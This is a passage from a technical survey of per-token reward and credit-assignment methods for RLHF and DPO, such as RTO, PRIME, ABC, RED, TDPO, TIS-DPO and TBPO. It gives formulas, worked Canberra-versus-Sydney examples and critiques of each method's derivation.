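A token can be a fragment with little meaning of its own, such as "Brit", "cod" or "redd" in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) score short segments of text instead. They start a new segment wherever the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities for the next token have high entropy, meaning the prediction is uncertain. After "Sierra", a model would probably give "Nevada" a high probability, so the two words would stay together.

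The reward model gives each segment one score, and training fits the average of these scores to the comparisons. Yin and colleagues chose the average after seeing that the preferred responses in their data contained key phrases that answered the question. They add that other datasets may need a different function. PPO then maximises the *sum* of the segment rewards.

If the reward model is fitted to the average of the segment scores but PPO maximises their sum, PPO can learn to write longer responses that are no better. Adding 1 to every segment's score changes no comparison of averages, so the labels can't rule out such a shift. But it adds 10 to the sum for a response of ten segments and 20 for a response of twenty.

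The normalisation in Yin and colleagues' method removes this particular error. For a segment at relative position $p$, where $p=1$ is the end of the response, PPO receives

$$\frac{r_\phi(s_t,a_t)-\text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)}, \qquad \text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu\log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma\log p + b_\sigma.$$

A regression on existing responses gives the four coefficients. If every score rises by 1, so does $b_\mu$, and the normalised reward stays the same. A smaller mismatch remains because the reward model averages segment scores, while PPO sums them. If normalisation is about the same at every position and a response has two segments with normalised scores of 2, adding a third with a score of 1 lowers the average from 2 to 1.67 but raises the sum from 4 to 5. The reward model would rank the shorter response higher, but the longer one would earn more reward under PPO.

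Some segments have around twenty tokens, so the method divides each segment's reward evenly among its tokens before running PPO. It needs no extra network because the fine-tuned model that sets the segment boundaries is also the reference policy, which PPO already runs to compute the penalty.

### Reinforced Token Optimization

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues propose, takes its per-token rewards from DPO. The practical version works as follows:

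1. Train a policy $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ on the comparisons with DPO, using the fine-tuned model as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Train a small ordinary reward model $r_\phi$ on the same comparisons.
3. Start a new policy $\pi$ from the reference policy and have it write responses to a batch of prompts.
4. Give every token in those responses a reward, using the formula below.
5. Update $\pi$ with PPO, then return to step 3.

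The reward for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$r_t = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases}\beta_3\, r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t=T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the log-ratio reward, which approximates the token's advantage under the best policy. The second is the usual penalty, and the third is a score for the whole response. In the main experiments, $\beta_1$ was 0.05, $\beta_2$ was 0.01 and $\beta_3$ was 1.

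It may seem odd to train a reward model when DPO already provides rewards. To see what the final score adds, set $\beta_3$ to zero. The best policy for the remaining reward follows from the same formula as in the derivation of DPO:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}.$$

If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, this is just the DPO policy, so PPO can only reproduce it. With the published settings the exponent is 5, so a response that DPO made twice as likely as under the reference policy would become 32 times as likely, before rescaling. In practice PPO stops well short of this limit, but it moves in that direction and amplifies DPO's mistakes along with its successes.

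Zhong and colleagues keep the final score because it helps prevent extremely long or short responses. They also cite evidence that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation. A plausible explanation for the effect on length is that log-ratio rewards add up over a response. If the tokens that the policy writes have slightly positive rewards on average, longer responses get a higher total reward, and if the average is slightly negative, shorter ones do. The final score is added only once, whatever the length, and it can be lower for a response that rambles or stops too soon.

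The final score also changes what PPO maximises. Excluding the penalty, the rewards for a response now sum to $\beta_1\ell_{\pi_{\text{dpo}}}(x,y) + \beta_3 r_\phi(x,y)$, a weighted combination of two estimates of the same total reward. DPO used $\beta = 0.1$, so if both estimates were perfect, the first term would equal half the true total, up to a constant for each prompt, and the second would equal all of it. The combination would then only multiply the reward by 1.5, which has the same effect as reducing the penalty by a third. Real estimates make different errors, so the best policy for the combination can differ from the best policy for either one.

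Zhong and colleagues also test a version that subtracts $\beta_1\ell_{\pi_{\text{dpo}}}(x,y)$ from the last token's reward, so that the total stays $r_\phi(x,y)$. The log-ratio rewards then act purely as potential-based shaping.

RTO adds a network, the DPO policy, but Zhong and colleagues estimate that its overall computing requirements are close to those of the standard pipeline. Their PPO baseline used four networks of about 8 billion parameters each: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. RTO used three networks of that size, plus a reward model and a value function of about 1 billion parameters each, for a total of roughly 26 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. The reduction comes from the two smaller networks, which developers could also use with ordinary PPO.

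### Updating the log-ratio reward during training

RTO leaves the DPO policy fixed while the policy in training produces responses less like those DPO was trained on. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards; Cui et al., 2025) keeps training the log-ratio reward on the policy's latest responses.

As Wang and colleagues explain, PRIME learns only from outcome labels, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Unlike RTO, it uses no human comparisons.

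PRIME builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which fits a log-ratio reward to labels on whole responses. One of the losses tested there, cross-entropy, treats $\sigma(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\phi}(x,y))$ as the probability that response $y$ is correct, where $\pi_\phi$ is a language model trained only to supply rewards. Each response has its own label, so the method needs no pairs. The label constrains the total reward itself, but not how it is divided among the tokens.

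In each round of PRIME, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and a checker marks each one right or wrong. PRIME trains $\pi_\phi$ on these marks and uses its log-ratios as per-token rewards. A token's advantage combines these rewards with the outcome of the whole response, and PRIME compares each response with the average of the others in its group. If one response out of four is correct, for example, the outcome part is $1-0=1$ for the correct response and $0-\frac13=-\frac13$ for each of the others.

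PRIME therefore needs an outcome label for every response it generates. This is easy when a program checks the answers, but it means PRIME's results cannot show whether per-token rewards reduce the number of human comparisons needed. PRIME also has to train and run an extra language model alongside the policy. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that leaving the reference model out of the reward calculation, which saves some computation, did not reduce accuracy for the models and tasks it considered.

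According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME applies only to tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes. The paper proposes an alternative for agents that act in several steps. This method fits the log-ratio reward to pairs of trajectories with a DPO-style loss, and gives one reward to each step instead of each token. Its reference is the policy from before the current update, so it changes during training.

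### Dividing the score of a finished response

An ordinary reward model produces one score, but it processes every token to do so. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use its attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each token when it computes the score. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights from the last layer, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescales them so that the weights $\alpha_t$ on the response's tokens sum to one. With a mixing parameter $w$ between 0 and 1, the reward is

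$$r_t = w\,\alpha_t\, r_\phi(x,y) + \begin{cases}(1-w)\,r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t=T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the reward model's scores for unfinished responses. Each token's reward is the change in score when that token arrives:

$$r_t = r_\phi(x,y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x,y_{<t}).$$

The reward model already computes an internal representation at every position, so RED only has to apply the final scoring layer to each one. Like ABC, it needs no new network or further training of the reward model, and it can keep part of the score on the last token.

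The table shows both methods applied to the two answers about Australia's capital, with $w=1$ for ABC. As before, the reward model gives the Canberra response a score of 2 and the Sydney response a score of 0. The attention weights and the scores for unfinished responses are invented, and the prompt alone scores 0.5.

| | The | capital | is | Canberra / Sydney | . | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
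| **Canberra:** attention weight | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| ABC reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Score so far | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | |
| RED reward | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| **Sydney:** ABC reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score so far | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | |
| RED reward | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

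RED's totals are both 0.5 lower than the original scores, because the sum of the changes is the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. RED is exactly potential-based shaping, with the score of the unfinished response as the potential, so the best policy does not change. (Li and colleagues describe their rewards as non-Markovian, because they depend on the previous prefix as well as the current one. But in the token-level decision process the state contains all the earlier tokens, so these are ordinary rewards for a state and an action.)

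Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models often score unfinished responses poorly. With RED, these poor scores add irregular rewards that PPO's value function has to learn to predict.

ABC keeps the original totals of 2 and 0, but it can still distort how PPO evaluates tokens. PPO evaluates a token by the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. With ABC, this sum is 1.5 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", a difference of 1.5 instead of 2. The other 0.5 went to the earlier words "The capital is" in the Canberra response. The same words received nothing in the Sydney response, although the policy made the same choices in both. With RED, the sums are 1.4 and −0.6, which gives the correct difference of 2.

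The error can even give the wrong word the higher reward. Suppose the reward model had scored the responses 102 and 100, which fits the comparisons equally well. Suppose also that the last three tokens hold 75% of the attention in the Canberra response and 85% in the Sydney response. The rewards from the chosen word onwards would then be 76.5 for "Canberra" and 85 for "Sydney", so PPO would train the model towards "Sydney". PPO implementations commonly normalise scores to have an average near zero, which limits the damage. A smaller $w$ also helps, because every token's credit then includes part of the final score.

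Chan and colleagues prove that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged, using the attention-weighted reward accumulated so far as the potential. A potential must depend only on the state. Theirs does if the unfinished response determines how it will end, as when the policy always picks its most likely token. They say the argument extends to random sampling by taking expectations. But the rewards PPO receives come from the one response the policy sampled. In the table, the accumulated reward after "The capital is" is 0.5 or 0, depending on a word the policy has not yet chosen.

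The paper's first version of ABC adds the attention-weighted rewards to the full final score, so the total reward doubles. This doesn't change the best policy unless there is a penalty, in which case it has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

*SCAR* (2025) argues that attention weights are only a heuristic measure of importance. It instead divides the score using Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Each piece of text gets credit equal to its average contribution to the score over all orders in which the pieces could be added. This division is more principled, but the credit for an early piece still depends on what comes after it.

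### Changing the size of each token's update

The two most recent methods end up leaving the reward alone and changing how strongly the algorithm updates each token. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that people usually judge sentences, for example whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. When labels are noisy and apply only to whole responses, they say, very fine division of the reward can amplify the noise. Their method therefore divides the score among sentences first, and only then among tokens:

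1. Delete one word from a sentence and score the response again, with up to three such variants for each sentence.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the change in score from the change in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The coefficients form an influence vector for the sentence.
3. Divide the score among the sentences with a rule based on Nash bargaining, another idea from game theory. If the influence vectors are all at right angles to one another, each sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector.
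4. Divide each sentence's share among its tokens, using a small network that trains alongside the policy.

On paper, the resulting token rewards sum to the original score. In practice, Chen and colleagues do not give them to PPO as rewards. They turn each token's share $w_t$ into a multiplier on the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right].$$

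Here $\bar w$ is the average share, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and clipping keeps the ratio within fixed limits. The shares are never negative, so the probabilities of all tokens in a response are pushed in the same direction. A bad sentence in a good response still becomes more likely, though perhaps by less than the sentences around it.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm has no value function. It compares several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage $A$, the response's score minus the group average, divided by a measure of spread $\sigma$. Their method, DATC, uses the gradient of the reward model to estimate which tokens matter. At each position, the gradient gives an estimate $C_t(b)$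 of how much better the score would be with token $b$ than with the policy's average choice. If $p_t$ is the policy's distribution over next tokens, the credit for the token $a_t$ that the policy chose is

$$d_t = \frac{C_t(a_t)}{\sigma}\,p_t(a_t)\big(1-p_t(a_t)\big) \;-\; \sum_{b\neq a_t}\frac{C_t(b)}{\sigma}\,p_t(b)^2.$$

This is the estimated rate at which the score would rise if an update made $a_t$ more likely. DATC then replaces $A$ with $A\,w_t$, where the weights $w_t$ are proportional to $\exp(A d_t/\tau)$ and average 1 over the response. The temperature $\tau$ keeps the weights within limits, which were 0.25 and 4 in the main experiments.

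In the Canberra example, suppose the policy chooses between "Canberra" and "Sydney" with equal probability and the gradient estimates are $C = 1$ and $C = -1$. The two responses have advantages of 1 and −1. With $\sigma=1$, $d_t$ is 0.5 for "Canberra", −0.5 for "Sydney", and zero wherever the policy has no real choice. DATC rescales these values within each response and gives the end marker a fixed weight of 1. In both responses, the city name has a weight of about 3.8, and the other words and the full stop have weights of about 0.3 each. The algorithm therefore reinforces "Canberra" and suppresses "Sydney" almost four times as strongly as GRPO would.

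Both methods keep the sign of the advantage. DATC also keeps its average over the response, as S2T-RLHF does before clipping. Unequal weights can still change the objective. With equal weights, updates to words that the good and bad responses share cancel out over many responses. Suppose instead that "capital" had a weight of 0.5 in the Canberra response and 1.2 in the Sydney response. Its average update would be proportional to $\frac12(0.5) - \frac12(1.2) = -0.35$, so training would make a harmless word less likely. The weights match in the DATC example, but they may not in general.

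Hu and colleagues prove that their weights give at least as large a predicted improvement in the score as equal weights. The proof uses a linear approximation to the reward model and assumes that each position's probabilities can be adjusted separately. In a real network, changing the parameters to adjust one position also affects the others.

### Effects on the objective and computing cost

The next table gives the total that each method assigns to a response before the penalty, with $r$ for the reward model's score.

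| Method | Networks added to the standard pipeline | Total for a response | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment rewards | None | Sum of normalised segment scores | Can favour a response with a lower average score |
| RTO | DPO policy | $\beta_1\ell_{\pi_{\text{dpo}}} + \beta_3 r$ | Mixes two estimates of the reward |
| RTO, shaping only | DPO policy | $r$, with $\beta_3=1$ | None |
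| ABC, added to the final score | None | $2r$ | Same as halving the penalty; updates can also be biased |
| ABC, mixed with the final score | None | $r$ | Total unchanged, but updates can be biased |
| RED | None | $r$ minus the prompt's score | None |
| S2T-RLHF | Small network for dividing credit | $r$ on paper; training rescales the advantage | Updates can be biased |
| DATC | None | $r$, with no reward for single tokens | Updates can be biased |

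Chen and colleagues timed several of these methods on a single GPU, with a 9-billion-parameter policy and a 2-billion-parameter reward model. A training step took 11.7 seconds with ordinary PPO, 13.2 with ABC, 21.2 with S2T-RLHF and 27.0 with SCAR. Most of S2T-RLHF's extra time, 8.8 seconds per step, came from estimating each sentence's influence, which requires scoring many altered responses. The small network that divides credit among tokens took only 0.6 seconds.

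DATC needs less computation because a single backward pass through the reward model gives the gradients at every position in a response. Hu and colleagues report that it uses 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO. However, DATC only works with reward models that split text into the same tokens as the policy.

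## Putting per-token credit inside the preference loss

DPO has no reinforcement learning stage that could use per-token rewards, so several methods change its loss instead and make some tokens count more than others. To see what they change, write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of one token, so that $\beta\ell_t$ is its log-ratio reward. The DPO loss for one comparison is $-\log\sigma(u)$, with

$$u = \beta\sum_t \ell^w_t - \beta\sum_t \ell^l_t.$$

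A gradient step pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down that of every token in the other, all with the same strength, $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$.

Equal pushes change some tokens' probabilities more than others. A token that already has a probability of 99% can hardly become more likely. The words before the two responses first differ have the same context in both, so their pushes cancel exactly. In the comparison about Australia's capital, DPO applies no net push to "The capital is" but changes the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney". It also makes the full stop more likely after "Canberra" and less likely after "Sydney", although no labeller cared about the full stops.

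### A weighted and an unweighted loss for one pair

A weighted loss multiplies each $\ell_t$ by a weight $w_t$. The table shows this for the Canberra and Sydney responses, with $\beta=1$ and log-ratios invented to represent a model partway through training. The weights average 1 over each response.

| | The / capital / is | City name | . | End | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra: log-ratio | 0 each | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
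| Sydney: log-ratio | 0 each | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Weight | 0.7 each | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | |
| Canberra: weighted | 0 each | 1.75 | −0.14 | −0.07 | 1.54 |
| Sydney: weighted | 0 each | −1.75 | 0.21 | 0.14 | −1.40 |

Without weights, $u$ is 0.6, which gives a predicted 65% chance that a labeller prefers Canberra and a loss of 0.437. With weights, $u$ is 2.94, the predicted chance is 95% and the loss is 0.052. If labellers prefer Canberra 88% of the time, as in the earlier example, DPO will keep widening the gap between the responses, while the weighted loss will start to narrow it. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, the weighted loss pushes the city names' log-ratios 2.5 times as hard as DPO does. By the stage shown here it pushes them only about a third as hard, so they change faster at first and stop sooner.

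If each weight is fixed and depends only on the state, the weighted loss has an exact meaning. Suppose the penalty for leaving the reference policy is $w(s)$ times as strong in state $s$. The derivation of the log-ratio reward then goes through as before and gives

$$\beta\,w(s)\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The values still cancel when summed over a response, so the weighted loss is DPO for an objective whose penalty varies by token. The larger a token's weight, the less the fully trained policy moves at that token. If only the city names changed, DPO would multiply the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" by 7.4, while the weighted loss would multiply them by only 2.2. Developers often stop after one pass over the data, and most pairs have only one label, so the faster start may matter more than the final balance.

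The cancellation fails if a weight depends on the chosen token, on later tokens or on which response won. Most published methods use such weights.

### TDPO: a divergence term for each token

TDPO leaves all the weights at 1 and adds a term for each token. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that the policy moved away from the reference policy much faster on dispreferred responses than on preferred ones during DPO training on film reviews. Their method controls this divergence at every token.

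It starts from a separate problem for each state in the data, which is to choose the next token so as to maximise its advantage under the reference policy, minus the usual penalty. The solution gives token $a$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp(Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta)$. Here $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ is the reward expected from $a$ onwards if the reference policy writes the rest. Solving for the advantage gives $\beta(\ell_t + D_t)$, where $D_t$ is the KL divergence from the policy's next-token probabilities to those of the reference policy, averaged under the reference policy. The loss becomes

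$$-\log\sigma\Big(u + \beta\sum_t D^w_t - \beta\sum_t D^l_t\Big).$$

Minimising it holds down divergence along the dispreferred response but encourages it along the preferred one.

TDPO assumes that the total reward is a sum of token rewards, which is true of any total reward. The advantages sum to the total reward minus the reference policy's expected reward for the prompt, so using them as token rewards is potential-based shaping with the reference policy's value as the potential. DPO's log-ratio reward uses the best policy's value $V^*$ as the potential instead.

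This difference changes the final policy. TDPO scores a token by how well the *reference* policy would continue, even though the trained policy would continue better. In the two-token example, DPO would learn the best policy from perfect data, which starts with $a$ 80% of the time, while TDPO would learn one that starts with $a$ 78% of the time.

### TIS-DPO: weights from two contrasting models

In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue that even preferred responses contain poor tokens, which DPO reinforces along with the good ones. They support this with an upper bound on the chance that the preferred response has the lower average token reward. The bound loosens as token rewards vary more, but this does not prove that the labels are noisier.

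Their method imagines an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward in every context, so that no token matters more than another. Importance sampling, a standard way to learn about one distribution from samples of another, then corrects for the difference between the real data and the ideal data. The correction gives each token a weight that is an exponential function of its reward. Since the reward is unknown, Liu and colleagues estimate it from two language models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, that favour good and bad text respectively:

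$$w_t = k\,e^{\mu\rho_t}, \qquad \rho_t = \log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The method clips $\rho_t$ to a fixed range because importance sampling can otherwise be very noisy. The constant $\mu$ is positive for the preferred response and negative for the losing one. With $k=1$, $\mu=\pm1$ and no clipping, "Canberra" in the preferred response has a weight of 2 if $\pi^+$ gives it twice the probability that $\pi^-$ does. "Sydney" in the losing response has the same weight if $\pi^+$ gives it half the probability that $\pi^-$ does. A good token in the losing response has a weight below 1, so training suppresses it less.

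There are three ways to build the two models:

- give one model contrasting prompts;
- fine-tune one copy on the winning responses and another on the losing ones;
- train one copy with DPO and another with DPO on reversed labels.

The second and third use only the existing comparisons, while the first also draws on what the model already knows about good and bad answers. With $K_t$ for the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy at token $t$, this time averaged under the policy, the loss is

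$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t w^w_t(\ell^w_t - K^w_t) - \beta\sum_t w^l_t(\ell^l_t - K^l_t)\Big).$$

The derivation of this formula takes $w_t$ outside an average over all possible next tokens. This step is valid only if every token in a given state has the same weight, but the method is meant to give good and bad tokens different weights. The loss is therefore a heuristic, even with perfect reward estimates.

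### TGDPO and T-REG: token rewards as guidance

In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a policy with ordinary DPO and compute its log-ratio reward $\hat r_t$ for each token in the dataset. They then train a new policy with token weights of $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ in preferred responses and $1-\alpha\hat r_t$ in rejected ones. The constant $\alpha$ must be small enough to keep the weights positive. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, two of the settings they tested, the weights hardly differ from 1. A token whose probability DPO doubled has a weight of 1.03 in a preferred response.

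Normalising terms also remain in the derivation, and they differ between the two responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that dropping them changes neither the best policy for a single comparison nor the directions that improve it, because the terms are constants inside an increasing function. But training has to balance many comparisons, and the constants affect how strongly each one influences the policy. If 88% of labellers prefer one response, the correct fit makes the weighted difference plus the constant equal 2. Without the constant, the weighted difference alone would have to equal 2, which gives a different policy.

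The loss is easier to interpret after multiplying out the weights:

$$-\log\sigma(u + \alpha S), \qquad S = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{both responses}} \hat r_t\,\beta\,\ell_t.$$

$S$ is large when the new policy agrees with the old DPO policy about individual tokens. Reversing the label changes the sign of $u$ but not $S$, so the two possible labels have "probabilities" of $\sigma(u+\alpha S)$ and $\sigma(-u+\alpha S)$, which add up to more than 1 whenever $S$ is positive. With $u=0$ and $\alpha S=1$, each response would beat the other 73% of the time. The loss therefore does not fit a Bradley–Terry model, and part of it rewards the new policy for imitating the old one, whatever the labellers chose. TIS-DPO has the same inconsistency because its weights also depend on which response won.

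T-REG keeps the two parts separate. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, leave the DPO loss unchanged and add a regulariser, an extra term that encourages the policy's log-ratio rewards to agree with a second set of token rewards. To compute these, they show a language model the complete response and ask it to rewrite the response, once to make it better and once to make it worse. The reward of a token is

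$$\hat r_t = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{eval}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{better}},y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{eval}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{worse}},y_{<t})}\right) - 0.5,$$

where $x_{\text{better}}$ and $x_{\text{worse}}$ are the two rewriting prompts. If "Canberra" is three times as likely under the first prompt as under the second, its reward is 0.25. All rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and two passes through the model are enough to score a whole response. In the experiments, the reference policy itself does the scoring.

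The full loss for one comparison is

$$-\log\sigma(u) - \alpha\,\sigma(-u)\,S,$$

with $S$ as before but using the new token rewards. Training treats the factor $\sigma(-u)$ as a constant, so the regulariser fades once the policy fits the pair well. The gradient is then $-\sigma(-u)$ times the gradient of $u+\alpha S$. TGDPO's gradient has exactly the same form, with $\sigma(-u-\alpha S)$ in front. Given the same token rewards, the two methods would push the policy in the same direction on every pair, differing only in how far.

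The important difference between TGDPO and T-REG is where their rewards come from. TGDPO computes them from a policy trained on the same comparisons, so they contain no new information about what people want. T-REG adds the language model's own knowledge of what makes an answer better. This could in principle make up for a shortage of comparisons, if the model can recognise mistakes when asked to rewrite the text. Zhou and colleagues use these rewards only as a regulariser because, they note, the totals may not match the labels. They checked the resulting token rewards on a few examples but did not measure their accuracy.

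### Se-DPO: weights that change during training

The methods so far compute their token estimates once, before the main training run. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked the log-ratio rewards through a DPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The tokens with the largest rewards early in training overlapped by only 56% with those late in training, so weights computed once may become outdated as training continues.

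Se-DPO recomputes the weights at every step from the policy in training. After a short period of ordinary DPO, about 4% of training, a very small neural network turns two numbers into a weight $c_t$ for each token. The first is the size of the token's log-ratio reward, regardless of sign. The second is the entropy of the reference policy's prediction at that point. Zhao and colleagues then rescale the weights to average 1 in each response and use the loss

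$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t c^w_t\,\beta\ell^w_t - \sum_t c^l_t\,\beta\ell^l_t\Big).$$

The weights do not depend on the label, so the probabilities of the two possible labels add up to 1. The method needs no second language model, and it increased training time by about 7% in one test.

The choice of inputs comes from a proposition that assumes each log-ratio reward is a true token reward plus independent noise. For a fixed weighted sum of reward *sizes*, the noise in the weighted sum of rewards is smallest when each token's weight is proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of its noise. A token with a true reward of 0.4 and a noise variance of 0.1 would thus have four times the weight of a token with a reward of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2. Zhao and colleagues use entropy as a proxy for the variance. The two were strongly correlated in their data, but they measured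 noise by how much a token's reward varied between checkpoints late in training, not by how far it was from the true reward.

The proposition assumes that a true token reward exists, and comparisons cannot identify one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and adopt the log-ratio reward as a convention. But even if the log-ratio rewards were exactly right, weighting them would distort their totals. In the two-token example, the best policy correctly predicts that people prefer $ab$ to $bb$ 67% of the time. If the weights were proportional to the size of each reward, the same policy would predict 80%, and the loss would move the policy away from the best one to correct the error introduced by the weights.

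Zhao and colleagues' explanation of the weights also contradicts their formula for the reward. They describe a large weight as a *weaker* penalty, which lets the policy move further from the reference policy at that token, and define $c_t$ as $\beta/\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the strength of the penalty at token $t$. But their formula multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta_t$, so the weight in the loss should be $\beta_t/\beta$. A large weight then means a stronger penalty, as in the exact derivation above. The method may still work, because larger weights speed up early changes, but the stated theory does not explain why.

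Other recent methods differ in where the weights come from or which tokens they apply to. *PORT* (2026) estimates token quality from the logits in each training batch, to cope with noisy labels without the extra model that TIS-DPO needs. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives weights between 0 and 1 to tokens in the rejected response only, so it can reduce DPO's penalty on a token but not increase it. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) derives its loss from an objective that weights the penalty token by token.

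### TBPO: a preference model for each token

In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object that TDPO and TIS-DPO still fit a preference model for whole responses and only spread its signal over the tokens. They want a policy that makes the best choice in every state, and argue that the earlier losses leave this goal implicit. But with unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, DPO already finds the best next-token probabilities in every state, so the objection matters mainly when data are limited.

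Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), models a preference between the tokens at the same position in the two responses. Given what came before each token, the one from the preferred response wins with probability

$$p_t = \sigma\big(S(s^w_t,y^w_t) - S(s^l_t,y^l_t)\big).$$

The TBPO-Q version uses $Q_{\text{ref}}$ as the score $S$, and the TBPO-A version uses the advantage under the reference policy. Once the responses differ, the two tokens have different contexts, so the formula has to allow for one context being better than the other. TBPO-Q trains a small extra network to estimate this difference between contexts, while TBPO-A estimates it from KL divergences.

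The training data are ordinary comparisons. The loss measures how far the policy's odds for each pair of tokens are from the odds in the data, using a Bregman divergence, a family of distance-like measures that includes the logistic loss as a special case. With the logistic version, up to a constant factor, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma(m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the policy's estimate of the difference in scores at position $t$, and $T$ is the length of the shorter response. DPO adds up the differences and applies one logistic function to the sum. TBPO applies the logistic function at each position, and the winning response counts as the winner at all of them. Any tokens beyond the length of the shorter response play no part.

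Nguyen and colleagues state in Theorem 4.3 that, with sufficient model capacity, the policy that minimises the TBPO divergence is the optimal policy for TDPO's token-level objective. The proof also assumes that the data cover every possible pair of responses. Even if the theorem holds, this policy starts with $a$ 78% of the time in the two-token example, which differs from the best policy for the usual penalised objective.

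The link between tokens and responses is a product rule:

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t.$$

This product rule conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model. The responses about Australia's capital share their first three words. Identical tokens in identical contexts have equal scores, so each of those words contributes a factor of ½. The chance that Canberra beats Sydney is then at most 1/8, when the true figure in the example is 88%. The same limit applies to the chance that Sydney beats Canberra, so the two probabilities cannot add up to 1.

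Multiplying the odds at each position instead of the probabilities would remove this contradiction. The odds for the whole comparison would then depend on the sum of the score differences, as in an ordinary response-level model. But comparisons would again determine only that sum, not the separate token preferences.

This limit affects the two scores differently. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for text, different per-token rewards always have different optimal action values. The same is true of $Q_{\text{ref}}$, so knowing it exactly would reveal how the reward is divided among tokens, which comparisons cannot reveal. Suppose the reference policy always finishes the sentence in the same way once it has named a city. If the Canberra response gets its reward of 2 at the end marker, the full stop after "Canberra" has a $Q_{\text{ref}}$ of 2 and the one after "Sydney" has 0, so TBPO-Q's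 model gives the first full stop an 88% chance of being preferred. If the reward comes at the word "Canberra" instead, both full stops have a $Q_{\text{ref}}$ of 0 and the chance is 50%. The total rewards are the same in both cases, so the preference labels are too. The training loss fits 88% either way, which amounts to assuming that the reward comes at the end.

Advantages do not have this ambiguity, because they depend only on the totals. In TBPO-A's model, the full stops have zero advantage wherever the reward arrives, so neither should be preferred. But the loss applies the response's label at every position, which pulls their predicted preference towards 88%.

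The failure of the product rule also changes the policy that training finds. In the two-token example, with unlimited comparisons and all pairs equally common, the logistic version of TBPO would choose $a$ first 76% of the time, not the 78% that the theorem predicts. The method of Rashid and colleagues, which also gives unfinished responses the labels of finished ones, would also choose $a$ first 76% of the time. The error is small here, and both versions of TBPO scored higher on average than DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO in Nguyen and colleagues' general benchmarks. But the theorem describes a perfect fit to data that cover every pair, and it doesn't bound the number of comparisons needed to get close to that fit.

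## Proofs that a fixed set of comparisons is enough

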